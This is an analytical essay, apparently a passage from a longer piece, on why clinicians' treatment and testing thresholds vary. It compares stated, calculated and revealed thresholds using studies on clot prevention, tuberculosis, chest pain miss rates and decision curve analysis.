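The preprint's revealed threshold of 0.55% comes from doctors whose calculator labelled every patient above 0.75% as high risk. *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* (Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that label mattered, using data from 131,441 admissions to the same hospitals between December 2020 and March 2023. Among patients with a calculated risk, doctors prescribed preventive drugs to 96% of those above the 0.75% cut-off and 37% of those below it. Above the cut-off, the share stayed at about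 95% however high the risk was.

If doctors were weighing the probability for themselves, there would be no reason for prescribing to level off exactly where the label changed, so the 0.55% partly measures how they responded to a threshold someone else chose. But they did not always follow that threshold. Even among patients with a risk between 0.2% and 0.3%, 30% got the drugs.

A single revealed threshold also describes few individual doctors. Doctors with at least 25 low-risk patients prescribed the drugs to anywhere from 1.75% to 100% of them, and the middle half of these doctors prescribed to between 32% and 76%. The low-risk patients who received the drugs had an average calculated risk of 0.40%, barely above the 0.37% of those who did not. But a previous clot made the odds of treatment 4.6 times as high, even though the calculated risk already included it.

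Many doctors may therefore be responding to risk factors instead of probabilities. Mittman and colleagues suggest that some doctors regard any patient with a recognised risk factor as high risk and everyone else as low risk. A doctor who thinks this way can still put a number on a slider when asked, but doesn't use that number to make the decision.

Doctors also chose whether to use the calculator, so it may not have caused the difference between 48% and 76%. In the interviews, clinicians who rarely used it or distrusted it often reported treating almost everyone, and they may have done so before it existed. Gunaratne and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of the calculator found a similar difference, 47% against 75%, but those figures also come from comparing doctors who chose to use it with doctors who did not.

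The journal version, *Estimated impact of model‐guided venous thromboembolism prophylaxis versus real‐world practice* (Mittman and Rothberg, 2026), better shows what doctors do without a calculator. It analyses 46,025 people, apparently nearly all of the same patients, and clinicians had consulted decision support for only a third of them.

Their results conflict with the revealed threshold of 1.25%. If half the patients at that risk received the drugs and treatment became more common as risk rose, fewer than half of those below 1% should have received them. Mittman and Rothberg report that more than half did. When they divided the patients into bands by risk, they found that doctors treated between 50% and 87% of the patients in each band. On those figures, the revealed threshold is near or below 0.31%, the lowest risk of any patient. The preprint reaches a similar conclusion about doctors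 who did not use the calculator, whose 76% treatment rate implies a threshold slightly under 0.3%.

The stated threshold of 5% is therefore 4 times the revealed threshold in the journal version, 9 times in the preprint, and about 17 times if the revealed threshold is 0.3%. The size of the gap is very uncertain, but the stated threshold is higher in all three cases.

### Comparing the same people

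None of these studies compares a doctor's stated threshold with that doctor's own prescribing. The survey took place in 2023, and the patients were in hospital between 2017 and 2021. Some of the doctors surveyed were still in training as residents and may not have worked at these hospitals during those years. The gap is therefore between what one group of doctors said and what an overlapping group had done at least two years earlier. The only comparison within individual doctors is between their answers to the two survey questions.

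Moss and colleagues compared how often individual clinicians said they used the calculator with their records, but did not make the same comparison for thresholds. Most of the 14 clinicians overestimated their use. One reported a rate of more than 60% over the previous six months but was in the group whose recorded rate over three months was below 20%. If clinicians can be this wrong about a simple habit, they may also be wrong about the risk at which they prescribe.

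In other areas of medicine, too, few studies compare clinicians' stated thresholds with their actual decisions. Most of the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed compare stated thresholds with calculated ones. The research most similar to the Cleveland work is about how much oxygen to give patients on ventilators, where the threshold is a blood oxygen level rather than a probability of disease. Too little oxygen is dangerous, but too much can injure the lungs.

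Helmerhorst, Schultz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-reported attitudes versus actual practice of oxygen therapy*, surveyed 215 doctors and nurses in the intensive care units of three Dutch hospitals. They also examined 107,888 blood samples taken in the same units over the year to March 2012, shortly before the survey. Most respondents chose 7 to 10 kilopascals as the acceptable range for blood oxygen pressure, but 73% of the samples were above 10.

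That figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because the question was about the lowest acceptable level. Someone who would tolerate 8 kilopascals could also accept 12. Elsewhere in the survey, between 88% and 98% of staff said they would reduce the oxygen at 16 kilopascals for patients with lung injury, sepsis, or poor blood supply to the heart or brain. But in the records, when the level was between 15 and 20 kilopascals, staff reduced neither the oxygen nor the ventilator's pressure setting before the next sample in 53% of cases.

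Most of this gap comes from patients who were breathing gas with no more than 40% oxygen. Staff left the settings alone or raised them in 65% of those cases, but in only 25% when the gas contained 40 to 60% oxygen and 14% when it contained 60 to 80%. The survey specified the patient's illness and blood oxygen level, and respondents may have pictured someone receiving a lot of oxygen. Staff treated patients like that roughly as they said they would. The survey was anonymous, so Helmerhorst and colleagues couldn't check whether those who said they would reduce the oxygen were the ones who did.

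## Is the variation error, a difference in values, or a fault of measurement?

Clinicians' stated thresholds differ from their colleagues', from the ones their own estimates imply, and from the ones they use with patients. These differences may have separate causes. Arithmetic errors could explain why a doctor's threshold conflicts with their own estimates, but they wouldn't explain why one English general practice refers far more healthy patients than another.

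### Do clinicians combine their estimates wrongly?

The Rwandan clinicians and officials in Paulin Basinga's survey stated a threshold more than four times as high as the one calculated from their own estimates. Basinga's team concluded that the respondents had made a mistake that training could correct. If so, the respondents should accept the calculated threshold once they see how it was derived. Djulbegovic and colleagues compare this with multiplying 3.4578 by 4,678, which few people can do in their heads, though they don't dispute a calculator's answer.

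Doctors do dispute low thresholds, however. Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi (2010), in *Why are clinicians reluctant to apply threshold theory?*, report that doctors in training sessions about tuberculosis fear that halving the threshold would double the number of people they treat, many of whom would not have the disease. The researchers think these doctors picture patients as spread evenly over all probabilities. But accurate tests push most patients towards a very high or very low probability, so a lower threshold should add only the few in between.

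A made-up example with 1,000 patients tests this idea. In the first column, the patients' chances of disease are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In the second, 500 patients have a 3% chance, 320 have a 95% chance, and the other 180 fall in between (40 each at 7%, 15% and 30%, and 60 at 60%). In the third, most patients are unlikely to be ill, and the number of patients above any threshold is inversely proportional to that threshold.

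| Threshold | Treated, even spread | Treated, two peaks | Treated, mostly low probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 380 | 50 |
| 20% | 800 | 420 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 460 | 200 |
| 5% | 950 | 500 | 400 |
| 2.5% | 975 | 1,000 | 800 |

An even spread of probabilities would not justify the doctors' fear. Halving the threshold from 40% to 20% would increase the number treated by a third, and halving it from 10% to 5% would increase it by only 6%. The number treated doubles with every halving only in the third column. Van den Ende and colleagues were right that few doctors expect two peaks, but their own survey suggests that few expect an even spread either. When they asked 38 workshop participants and three tutors how they thought probabilities were distributed, 27 chose a curve skewed one way or the other, 11 chose a bell curve, two chose a curve with a peak at each end, and one chose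 a flat distribution.

Two peaks are also reassuring only while the threshold stays between them. In the example, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2.5% takes it past the lower peak, and the number treated rises from 500 to 1,000. Van den Ende, Mugabekazi and colleagues (2010) found something similar with real patients in *Effect of applying a treatment threshold in a population*. They calculated a threshold of 2.6% for 300 Rwandans with a chronic cough, which meant treating all of them. Doctors who expect a low threshold to mean treating a great many patients may therefore be right.

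Under the formula, the number of patients treated is no reason to raise the threshold. Of the 500 people added in the last step of the example, 15 have the disease. If 2.5% is the correct threshold, treating a sick person does 39 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so treating all 500 does 585 units of good and 485 of harm. Van den Ende and colleagues likewise found that a threshold of 2.6% minimised total harm however common tuberculosis was. But their calculation left out cost. A clinic without the staff or drugs for 500 more patients has good reason to object, even if its doctors have never thought about distributions.

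### Do they misjudge the probability of disease?

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, measured the error in clinicians' estimates of the probability of disease. In 2018 and 2019, 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, read four short cases. For each case, they estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel determined the correct ranges from published research.

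| Median estimate (range from evidence) | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

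Every median estimate is too high. Morgan and colleagues summarise the errors as two- to tenfold, but some are larger. The estimate for breast cancer before the mammogram is 17 to 25 times the correct figure.

Much of the error is in the probability that practitioners assign before the test. Someone who starts at 5% for breast cancer and interprets a positive mammogram perfectly will reach an estimate between 41% and 63%, and the median practitioner's estimate fell in that range. Practitioners also misread some results. The typical participant took a positive exercise test to multiply the odds of disease by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. Another question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median participant thought that someone with a positive result had a 95% chance of having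 the disease, when the correct answer is 2%.

Such errors could produce a lot of variation without any difference in values. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of participants would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia, and after a positive urine culture, 71.1% would prescribe them for a urinary infection. In both cases, about a quarter of participants had estimated the probability of infection at 30% or less. If everybody shared a treatment threshold just above 30%, the percentages prescribing antibiotics would be close to those observed. The published results don't show whether the participants who withheld antibiotics were the ones with low estimates, so this is only a possibility.

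Some of the errors may be less serious than they look. The urinary case describes a man with no pain or difficulty urinating, and a participant who counts any bacteria in the urine as an infection would give a much higher estimate than the panel. Just over half of the participants were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients are more often seriously ill. An overestimate doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. If the threshold for pneumonia is below 10%, as the Institute of Medicine's primer suggests, then prescribing antibiotics after a negative X-ray is correct, because the true probability of pneumonia is 10 to 19%.

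Overestimation on this scale could explain the gap between what the Cleveland Clinic's doctors said and what they prescribed. It can't explain disagreement among doctors who accept the same probability, as in the embolism experiment. It also doesn't explain why stated thresholds for tuberculosis are so high, because doctors can state a threshold without estimating any patient's probability of disease.

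### Values, and costs the formula leaves out

Values alone can change a threshold a lot. In 2018, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated thresholds from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a blood clot and several months of treatment. Continuing the drug cut the risk of another clot by 81% but caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, continuing is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. A few would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

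Thresholds can therefore differ about twentyfold among people who agree on every fact about this drug, far more than they differ among the middle half of the glaucoma specialists.

Whether those differences are legitimate depends on whose values they are. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, use a definition of overuse that includes care fully informed patients would not have wanted. By that standard, patients who fear strokes and patients who fear bleeding should get different treatment. But a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. The Canadian physicians who would accept 1 extra bleed and those who would accept 22 can't both be following the same patient's wishes.

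Differences in values also don't explain why people contradict themselves. The Cleveland doctors answered two questions about the same threshold, and their answers to one were unrelated to their answers to the other. A doctor with unusual values should have given unusual answers to both.

Clinicians may instead be weighing things that researchers left out of the formula. A doctor who could be sued for missing a heart attack has a reason to test at a lower probability than the patient's health alone would justify, and a doctor with no free beds has a reason to require a higher one. Djulbegovic, van den Ende and colleagues (2015), in *When is rational to order a diagnostic test, or prescribe treatment*, suggest that the formula would predict decisions better if it included costs, patients' other illnesses and doctors' attitudes to uncertain treatment effects. Scarffe and colleagues reviewed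 95 articles, 44 of which discuss such contextual or subjective influences.

A shortage is a proper reason to raise a threshold, because treating one patient unnecessarily in a crowded clinic can deprive another of care. Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker reason to lower one, because a lawsuit mainly harms the doctor, and the patient gets little from an unnecessary scan done to prevent it.

This explanation's weakness is that some omitted consequence can always account for a threshold that is too high or too low. We can test it only by estimating how bad that consequence would have to be. In the South Asian tuberculosis survey, the omitted harms of unnecessary treatment would have to be implausibly large, so the option to wait is a more likely omission.

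### Is expected utility the wrong standard?

All these explanations accept that a doctor should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The 2015 review by Djulbegovic and colleagues, including Pauker himself, questions this. It concludes that medicine has not settled what counts as a rational decision, and that limited evidence favours two other accounts of what doctors do. In the regret model, doctors choose the option they expect to regret least if it turns out to be wrong. Two-system models combine this kind of quick, emotional judgement with deliberate calculation. In the version in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, anticipated regret shifts the doctor's threshold away from the calculated one, and shifts it further in doctors who rely more on intuition.

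The main evidence comes from a 2014 experiment by Djulbegovic and colleagues, in which 41 participants made six treatment decisions each. The published results add up to 168 of the 246 decisions correctly predicted by expected utility, 187 by regret and 208 by the two-system model. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.75 for the two-system model against expected utility and 2.61 against regret. These two figures were almost certainly swapped, because each is at the centre of the other's confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. Correcting this makes the two-system model's advantage over expected utility larger.

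But the regret model uses the same threshold formula as expected utility, 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), and differs only in taking *B* and *H* from each doctor's own ratings instead of published figures. Its better predictions may therefore show only that doctors have their own values, which expected utility allows. A fairer comparison would have given both models the doctor's own weights. The two-system model also wrongly predicted that 11 of the 41 participants would not treat the most favourable embolism case, when all of them did.

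Regret theory is popular among researchers. In Scarffe and colleagues' review, it appears in 24 of the 68 articles that name a theory. However, the review excluded articles based solely on expected utility, so this count is weak evidence of which theory is more accurate.

In *Rational decision making in medicine*, Djulbegovic and colleagues argue more broadly that a decision can be rational under one theory and irrational under another. Their example is breast screening. For every 1,000 women over 50 who have annual mammograms for ten years, screening prevents one death from breast cancer, but 50 to 200 women have a false alarm and 2 to 10 lose a breast unnecessarily. Some women will accept this and others will not, and neither group is wrong. The argument is convincing for screening, although differences in values would justify both choices without a second theory of rationality. But anyone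 who chooses the theory after seeing the decision could excuse almost any threshold.

### Counting an outcome twice

Sometimes the calculated threshold is wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) show how this can happen when someone puts the rivaroxaban trial's results into the original formula without considering the disease. Without the drug, 7.1% of patients had another clot. For every 100 patients, the drug prevents about 5.8 clots (81% of them) but causes 4.8 bleeds. The formula gives a threshold of 4.8/5.8, or 83%.

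A doctor who took this literally would continue the drug only if another clot were at least 83% likely, which nobody recommends. The benefit of 5.8 already includes the 7.1% chance of a clot, but the formula mistakenly multiplies it by that chance again. Counting the chance once gives the 5.9% threshold. The two numbers are the same break-even point, since 83% of 7.1% is 5.9%.

The paper calls double counting a considerably more compelling explanation for the gap between theory and practice than doctors' departures from expected utility. This explanation works for some preventive treatments, but double counting always makes the calculated threshold too high. In tuberculosis, the calculated threshold is already far below the one doctors state, so lowering it to correct for double counting would widen the gap. Tuberculosis is also a present infection, separate from the death or disability that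 treatment prevents.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also overstate how well their corrected thresholds match clinical guidelines. In the guidelines, a 3% risk of another clot is low, 15% is intermediate and anything above 30% is high. Only the 3% figure falls within the paper's range of 0.3 to 5.9%. The guideline figures also cover five years, whereas the trial lasted 6 to 12 months.

### Do the questions create the answers?

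Perhaps many clinicians have no threshold until a researcher asks for one. A practitioner in Morgan and colleagues' study said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and some of the Paris maternity staff said something similar about prognostic thresholds. People who have never used such a number have to make one up, and the format of the question may influence their choice, as the slider may have done at the Cleveland Clinic.

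Jacobs and colleagues used two methods to measure how probable drug-resistant tuberculosis had to be before a clinician should treat for it instead of ordinary tuberculosis. When a panel of 19 weighed the harms in a structured group exercise, the threshold was 50.9%, while vignettes gave 35.9%. A second panel of 19 did the group exercise and arrived at 50.1%, so changing the method made much more difference than changing the people. An online group of eight weighed the harms twice, and its threshold fell from 60.7% to 51.8%.

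A gap of 15 percentage points between methods undermines any precise claim about what doctors' thresholds are, but it is too small to explain the tuberculosis surveys, where one of the stated and calculated thresholds is many times the other. The way doctors are questioned also cannot explain variation in medical records. Thresholds in the English general practices varied by more than chance could explain, although nobody had asked the practices to state one.

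### Opposite errors in tuberculosis and chest pain

Stated thresholds are higher than calculated ones for tuberculosis but lower for chest pain in emergency departments, because doctors say they would tolerate fewer missed heart attacks than the calculated threshold for further testing seems to allow. A general bias towards or against action would shift the stated thresholds in the same direction in both cases.

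| Explanation | Could it make tuberculosis thresholds too high? | Could it make chest pain thresholds too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Combining estimates wrongly | Yes, if people avoid very small numbers | Not for the same reason |
| Misjudging whether the patient is ill | No | No |
| Different values | Hardly, since clinicians' own weights give low thresholds | Yes |
| Costs left out of the formula | Yes, such as workload or the option to wait | Yes, such as lawsuits |
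| Regret | Only if unnecessary treatment causes more regret | Yes, if a missed case causes more |
| Counting an outcome twice | No, it has the opposite effect | Possibly |
| Wording of the question | Yes | Yes |

Only omitted costs and the wording of the question easily explain both conditions. Regret could fit if doctors mostly feared unnecessary treatment in tuberculosis and missed cases in chest pain. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that tuberculosis doctors consider it worse to cause harm than to allow it. But the Rwandan calculation they cite combined cost and regret, and in Sreeramareddy and colleagues' survey, regret slightly lowered the threshold.

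The wording of the question may explain much of the contrast. Researchers usually ask emergency doctors for an acceptable miss rate, which is the share of patients sent home who could have the disease without the doctor finding that share too high. This rate is an average over everyone sent home, whereas a threshold is the risk above which the doctor would test a patient. Suppose a doctor tests everybody with a risk above 2% and sends the rest home. If the risks of those sent home are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, then 1% of them have the disease. The doctor could truthfully report an acceptable miss rate of 1% and a threshold of 2%. Comparing the miss rate with a calculated threshold of 2% would make the doctor look twice as cautious as the formula requires.

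The best-supported explanations for differences between colleagues' thresholds are that they hold different values and consider different unstated costs. Misjudged probabilities add to the variation in practice. Omitted costs, errors in combining the inputs and the question format all remain possible explanations for the gap between stated and calculated thresholds. Double counting matters only for particular calculations. Nobody has yet shown that regret leads doctors to choices that expected utility, calculated with their own values, could not reproduce.

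### A study that could separate the explanations

In the 1980s, researchers called for comparisons between doctors' actual thresholds and calculated ones, but *When is rational to order a diagnostic test, or prescribe treatment* says the call went unheeded for almost 30 years. Later studies have mostly measured only one or two kinds of threshold at a time, often in different people. To tell whether the variation comes from error, differences in values, or faulty measurement, a study would have to obtain every kind of threshold from the same doctors, for at least one disease with a low calculated threshold and one with a high one.

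Each doctor would first state a threshold in two formats, and again a few weeks later. Answers that changed with the format or the date would be evidence of a fault of measurement. The doctor would then judge several dozen vignettes, half of which gave the probability of disease. If doctors disagreed much less in the half with probabilities given, misjudged probabilities would explain the difference. Some vignettes would appear twice, to measure how erratic each doctor is.

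Other details would vary at random, such as whether the hospital had free beds, whether the patient could return in two weeks and whether the doctor had legal protection. A doctor whose threshold changed with these details would be weighing consequences that the usual formula omits. Some vignettes would also include the patient's feelings about each possible harm. This should resolve disagreements that came only from doctors guessing at patients' wishes, but not those that came from doctors applying their own values.

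In the last and most informative step, the researchers would show each doctor the threshold calculated from his or her own estimates, explain the calculation, and ask whether the doctor would adopt that threshold or keep the original one. Doctors who had combined their estimates incorrectly should adopt the calculated threshold. Those who refused would have to name what the formula had left out and say how bad it was, so that the researchers could add it and recalculate. If the new threshold still differed from the one the doctor wanted to keep, the omission would not fully explain the difference. The researchers could then compare each doctor's final threshold with how that doctor treated real patients over the following year.

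## Does publishing or agreeing on a threshold make decisions more consistent?

When doctors disagree about a threshold, a professional body can publish one and ask them all to use it. American emergency physicians have tried this for chest pain. The pain usually has a harmless cause, but a few of the patients who go home after reassuring tests will have a heart attack, die or need a blocked artery reopened within a month. Doctors call these outcomes major adverse cardiac events.

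Jeffrey Kline's research team calculated a test threshold of about 2%. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) explain in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* that at that risk, further tests are at least as likely to harm the patient as to help.

Many doctors want the risk to be much lower before they stop testing. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed emergency physicians for *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, and later papers describe the result differently. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a trial in Asia, gives the tolerable rate of missed events as less than 1%. In *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event*, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) say the result is similar to their own finding that half of respondents would accept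 no more than 0.1%.

*Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) reused the 2013 question. In 2018, the team asked 509 people at an emergency medicine conference, most of them doctors, what risk of a missed event would be low enough to stop investigating and discharge a fit patient aged 50 to 60. If each answer is a threshold for that patient, it implies a cost ratio in which the false alarm is an unnecessary investigation.

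| Highest acceptable risk | Respondents | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72 (14%) | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 169 (33%) | 999 |
| 0.25% | 51 (10%) | 399 |
| 0.5% | 67 (13%) | 199 |
| 1% | 118 (23%) | 99 |
| 2% | 30 (6%) | 49 |
| 4% | 2 (under 1%) | 24 |

The two descriptions of the 2013 survey can both be right, since anyone who insists on a risk of 0.1% also wants one below 1%. But it matters a lot whether "less than 1%" includes 1%, because in 2018, 71% of respondents chose a figure below 1% and 94% chose 1% or below.

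Later that year, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) published a policy stating that most patients and providers would accept a miss rate of 1 to 2%, which most of the conference respondents would not have accepted. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* acknowledges that most emergency physicians aim for less than 1%, but says the committee considered 2% more realistic because further testing may not do more good than harm at that level of risk.

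The formal recommendations in ACEP's policy, *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, do not include the 1 to 2% figure. In them, ACEP states that a low HEART score, which combines the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test, predicts a miss rate of 0 to 2%. It also advises against routine further testing before discharge in low-risk patients once a heart attack has been ruled out. A doctor can follow this advice without a threshold in mind.

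A doctor could hardly keep to a miss rate of 0.1%. Weinstock and colleagues cite event rates of 1.7% in the Netherlands and 0.8% in North America for patients with low scores. They also cite their own earlier study of 7,266 patients admitted after reassuring tests, of whom four (0.06%) came to serious harm in hospital. That study did not count later events or procedures to reopen arteries, so whether 0.1% is achievable depends partly on what counts as a miss.

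Admitting a patient also carries risk. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. A fit 55-year-old with chest pain is much safer than the average inpatient, but even a tenth of the average risk would be about 0.06%, which is higher than the risk that 14% of respondents said they would accept.

### A shared miss rate allows different decisions

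Even if every doctor accepted ACEP's figure, they could treat the same patient differently. The figure is an average over everyone sent home, so how many patients a doctor can send home while meeting it depends on how well the doctor can tell patients apart. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous heart problem. The first sends 700 home and misses 7 cases, while the second, with poorer tests, sends 200 home and misses 2. Both have a miss rate of 1%, but the second investigates 800 people and the first only 300.

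Harskamp and colleagues asked 313 Dutch general practitioners how many missed cases of acute coronary syndrome and how many unnecessary referrals they would accept. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% would accept missing between 0.1% and 1% of cases. Three-quarters would accept no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each case found. The researchers argue that clinical judgment alone can't meet both targets, because doctors would have to refer almost everyone to miss fewer than 1% of cases.

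But referring everyone misses the second target only if fewer than about 2% of the patients have the condition. Harskamp and colleagues give 5% as the usual share among patients with acute chest pain. At that rate, referring everyone would produce only 19 unnecessary referrals per case. The conflict is more plausible for patients without typical symptoms, who presumably have the condition less often.

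### Did the chest pain policy change anyone's mind?

Samuels and colleagues repeated the survey at the same conference in 2021, three years after the policy, and opinion seems to have been just as divided as before. Half of the 126 respondents would accept no more than 0.1%, compared with 47% in 2018, and 31% chose 1% or 2%, compared with 29% in 2018.

However, these surveys could easily have missed a real change. Even if both samples had been random, which they weren't, the share choosing 1% or 2% could have fallen by 7 percentage points or risen by 11. In 2018, 37% of attendees responded, but only about 6% did in 2021, when the conference was online only. Americans made up 78% of the first group and roughly half of the second, so the larger share of foreign respondents could have hidden a change among the doctors whom ACEP's policy addresses.

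The respondents were also not necessarily the same people, and they were not asked whether they had read the policy. Some may never have heard of it, while others may have read it and disagreed. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to question the same doctors before and after a policy and check whether they sent more patients home.

The answer options in a survey may affect the thresholds clinicians state as much as any policy does. At the conference, four of the eight options were below 1%, and the median answer was 0.25%. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance*, a trade press article, describes a survey with five options, with 1% in the middle. Emergency staff accepted a 1% miss rate for nearly every dangerous diagnosis listed, including heart attack, meningitis and ectopic pregnancy. Delay does more harm in some of these conditions than in others,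 so the staff seem more likely to have followed a convention or been drawn to the middle option than to have weighed the harms. An earlier survey at two Boston hospitals, reported in MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*, found that a narrow majority favored 1 to 2%.

There is some evidence that doctors would act differently if they believed a miss rate had official backing. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said they would not have admitted the patient in 29% of cases if a miss rate of 1 to 2% had been acceptable. But the question was hypothetical, and a policy does not guarantee that a court or an employer will forgive a missed heart attack. A threshold may have more influence when clinicians see it on the screen as they decide, as they did with the high-risk label in the Cleveland Clinic's clot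 calculator.

Not all researchers have adopted ACEP's range either. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) treats a miss rate under 1% as the commonly accepted standard. Two of the four risk scores it tests meet that standard, with miss rates of 0.70% and 0.96%, and two fail, with 1.2% and 1.5%. All four would pass at 2%. Each score missed between two and six patients, so chance could account for which ones passed.

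### Agreeing on a threshold in a group

Doctors might be more willing to use a threshold they helped to set. Jacobs and colleagues tested a method for setting one with 95 postgraduate students, most of them doctors, in seven groups. Keter and colleagues later used the same method for tuberculosis. Participants first list the harms of each kind of mistake, and the organisers reword the list so that no two harms overlap and nothing important is missing. Each participant then rates how important it is to avoid each harm, and the group discusses the ratings. Finally, each participant divides 100 points among the harms. The group's threshold is the average of its members' thresholds.

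Dividing the points is equivalent to using the treatment formula. The harms of unnecessary action correspond to *H*, and the harms of failing to act correspond to *B* because they are the benefits a patient loses. Someone who gives 25 points to *H* and 75 to *B* has a threshold of 25/(25 + 75), or 25%.

The groups considered whether to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, whether to isolate someone who might have COVID-19 early in the pandemic, and whether to switch a patient with HIV to second-line drugs in the early 2000s, when tests to confirm that the first drugs had failed were scarce.

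| Decision | Group | Harms of acting / of not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | In person, first | 9 / 5 | 50.9% |
| | In person, second | 5 / 3 | 50.1% |
| | Online, first | 7 / 4 | 60.7%, then 51.8% |
| | Online, second | 7 / 4 | 53.1% |
| HIV | In person | 4 / 7 | 24.3% |
| | Online | 7 / 6 | 45.6%, then 41.5% |
| COVID-19 | In person | 5 / 3 | 43.3% |

The second figure in a cell comes from groups that divided their points again. The tuberculosis groups' thresholds ended up within 3 percentage points of each other, but the HIV groups' were still 17 percentage points apart. If a patient had a 35% chance of needing the new drugs, one HIV group would switch the patient to them and the other wouldn't.

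The HIV groups may have disagreed partly because the group with the lower threshold listed only four harms of switching unnecessarily, while the other listed seven. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that people would have given some points to any further harm an organiser suggested. If so, whoever writes the final list can move the threshold by splitting one harm into two.

Groups with similar average thresholds can also contain members who disagree. The confidence interval for the first tuberculosis group implies a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points among its 19 members, so roughly a third of them would have had a personal threshold below 35% or above 67%. Yet participants agreed whenever the organisers asked whether they would accept the group's threshold for a real health programme.

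That is encouraging, but students may not want to contradict their teachers, and accepting a threshold in class is easier than withholding a drug because of it. The COVID-19 group's answers to vignettes implied a threshold of 24.3%, far below the 43.3% from the group exercise. Discussion also didn't remove the errors that a formula would prevent. For example, some participants argued strongly for avoiding death even when a wrong decision would rarely cause a death.

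### One number for every patient

Even a threshold that everyone follows may be wrong for many patients. American guidelines recommend that a healthy woman consider preventive treatment, such as a drug, if her five-year risk of breast cancer is above about 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, found no explanation for this number in the guideline's documentation. They also find it odd that the number doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, which can change how much a woman stands to gain or lose.

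They contrast it with advice on screening for bowel cancer. That advice implies a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75, and rules out screening after 85, when the harms are likely to outweigh any benefit.

Their mathematical argument shows how much harm a single threshold can do. Suppose a healthy, untreated person scores 1 and an ill, untreated person scores 0. If treatment always cures the disease but has side effects, a treated person scores *U*, whether ill or not. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected score without treatment is 1 − *p*, so treatment is better when *p* is above 1 − *U*.

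Suppose a guideline sets a 50% threshold for two equally large groups, one with *U* = 0.8 and a correct threshold of 20%, the other with *U* = 0.2 and a correct threshold of 80%. In the worst case, everyone in the first group has a risk of exactly 50% and everyone in the second has a risk just above it. Each patient in the first group goes untreated and loses 0.3, while each patient in the second gets treatment and loses almost 0.3. The average loss is then about 0.3, even though every risk estimate is perfect.

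A doctor with no risk estimates could do better in the worst case by treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. This policy loses at most 0.2 per patient, which happens if nobody in the first group is ill and everybody in the second is.

The example depends on the correct thresholds being far apart. If they were 1% for younger women and 3% for older ones, a common threshold of 2% would lose at most 0.01 per patient, half the worst-case loss from ignoring risk estimates. Dominitz and Manski don't calculate the correct thresholds for breast cancer, so their objection shows that the 1.7% threshold needs a justification, but not that it does much harm.

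Researchers who develop prediction models can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting how useful the model is at many of them. This is the purpose of decision curve analysis, the method that Vickers and colleagues explain. For a threshold *p* and *n* patients, it calculates

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The last term converts false alarms into the same unit as detected cases, using the ratio of harms that the threshold implies. Suppose 140 of 1,000 men have aggressive prostate cancer. At a threshold of 10%, a model selects 130 of them for biopsy, along with 470 men who don't have it. Each false alarm counts as a ninth of a detected cancer, so the net benefit per 1,000 men is 130 − 470/9, or about 78. Biopsying everyone gives about 44. At a threshold of 20%, the model selects 110 men with aggressive cancer and 240 without, for a net benefit of 50.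 Biopsying everyone then gives −75.

A doctor who favours 10% and one who favours 20% can therefore both conclude that the model is worth using, but they will still send different men for biopsies. That difference is desirable if each doctor is following the patient's wishes. If the doctors are applying their own preferences, a range of thresholds does not remove the inconsistency.

Dominitz and Manski's results support leaving the threshold to whoever makes the decision, provided the model is accurate. If the model is systematically wrong for some patients, the formula's threshold may not be the best one to use with that model. A guideline could instead list several thresholds for patients with different stakes and explain the reasoning for each, so that a doctor could tell when a patient was an exception.

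### Language models that repeat themselves
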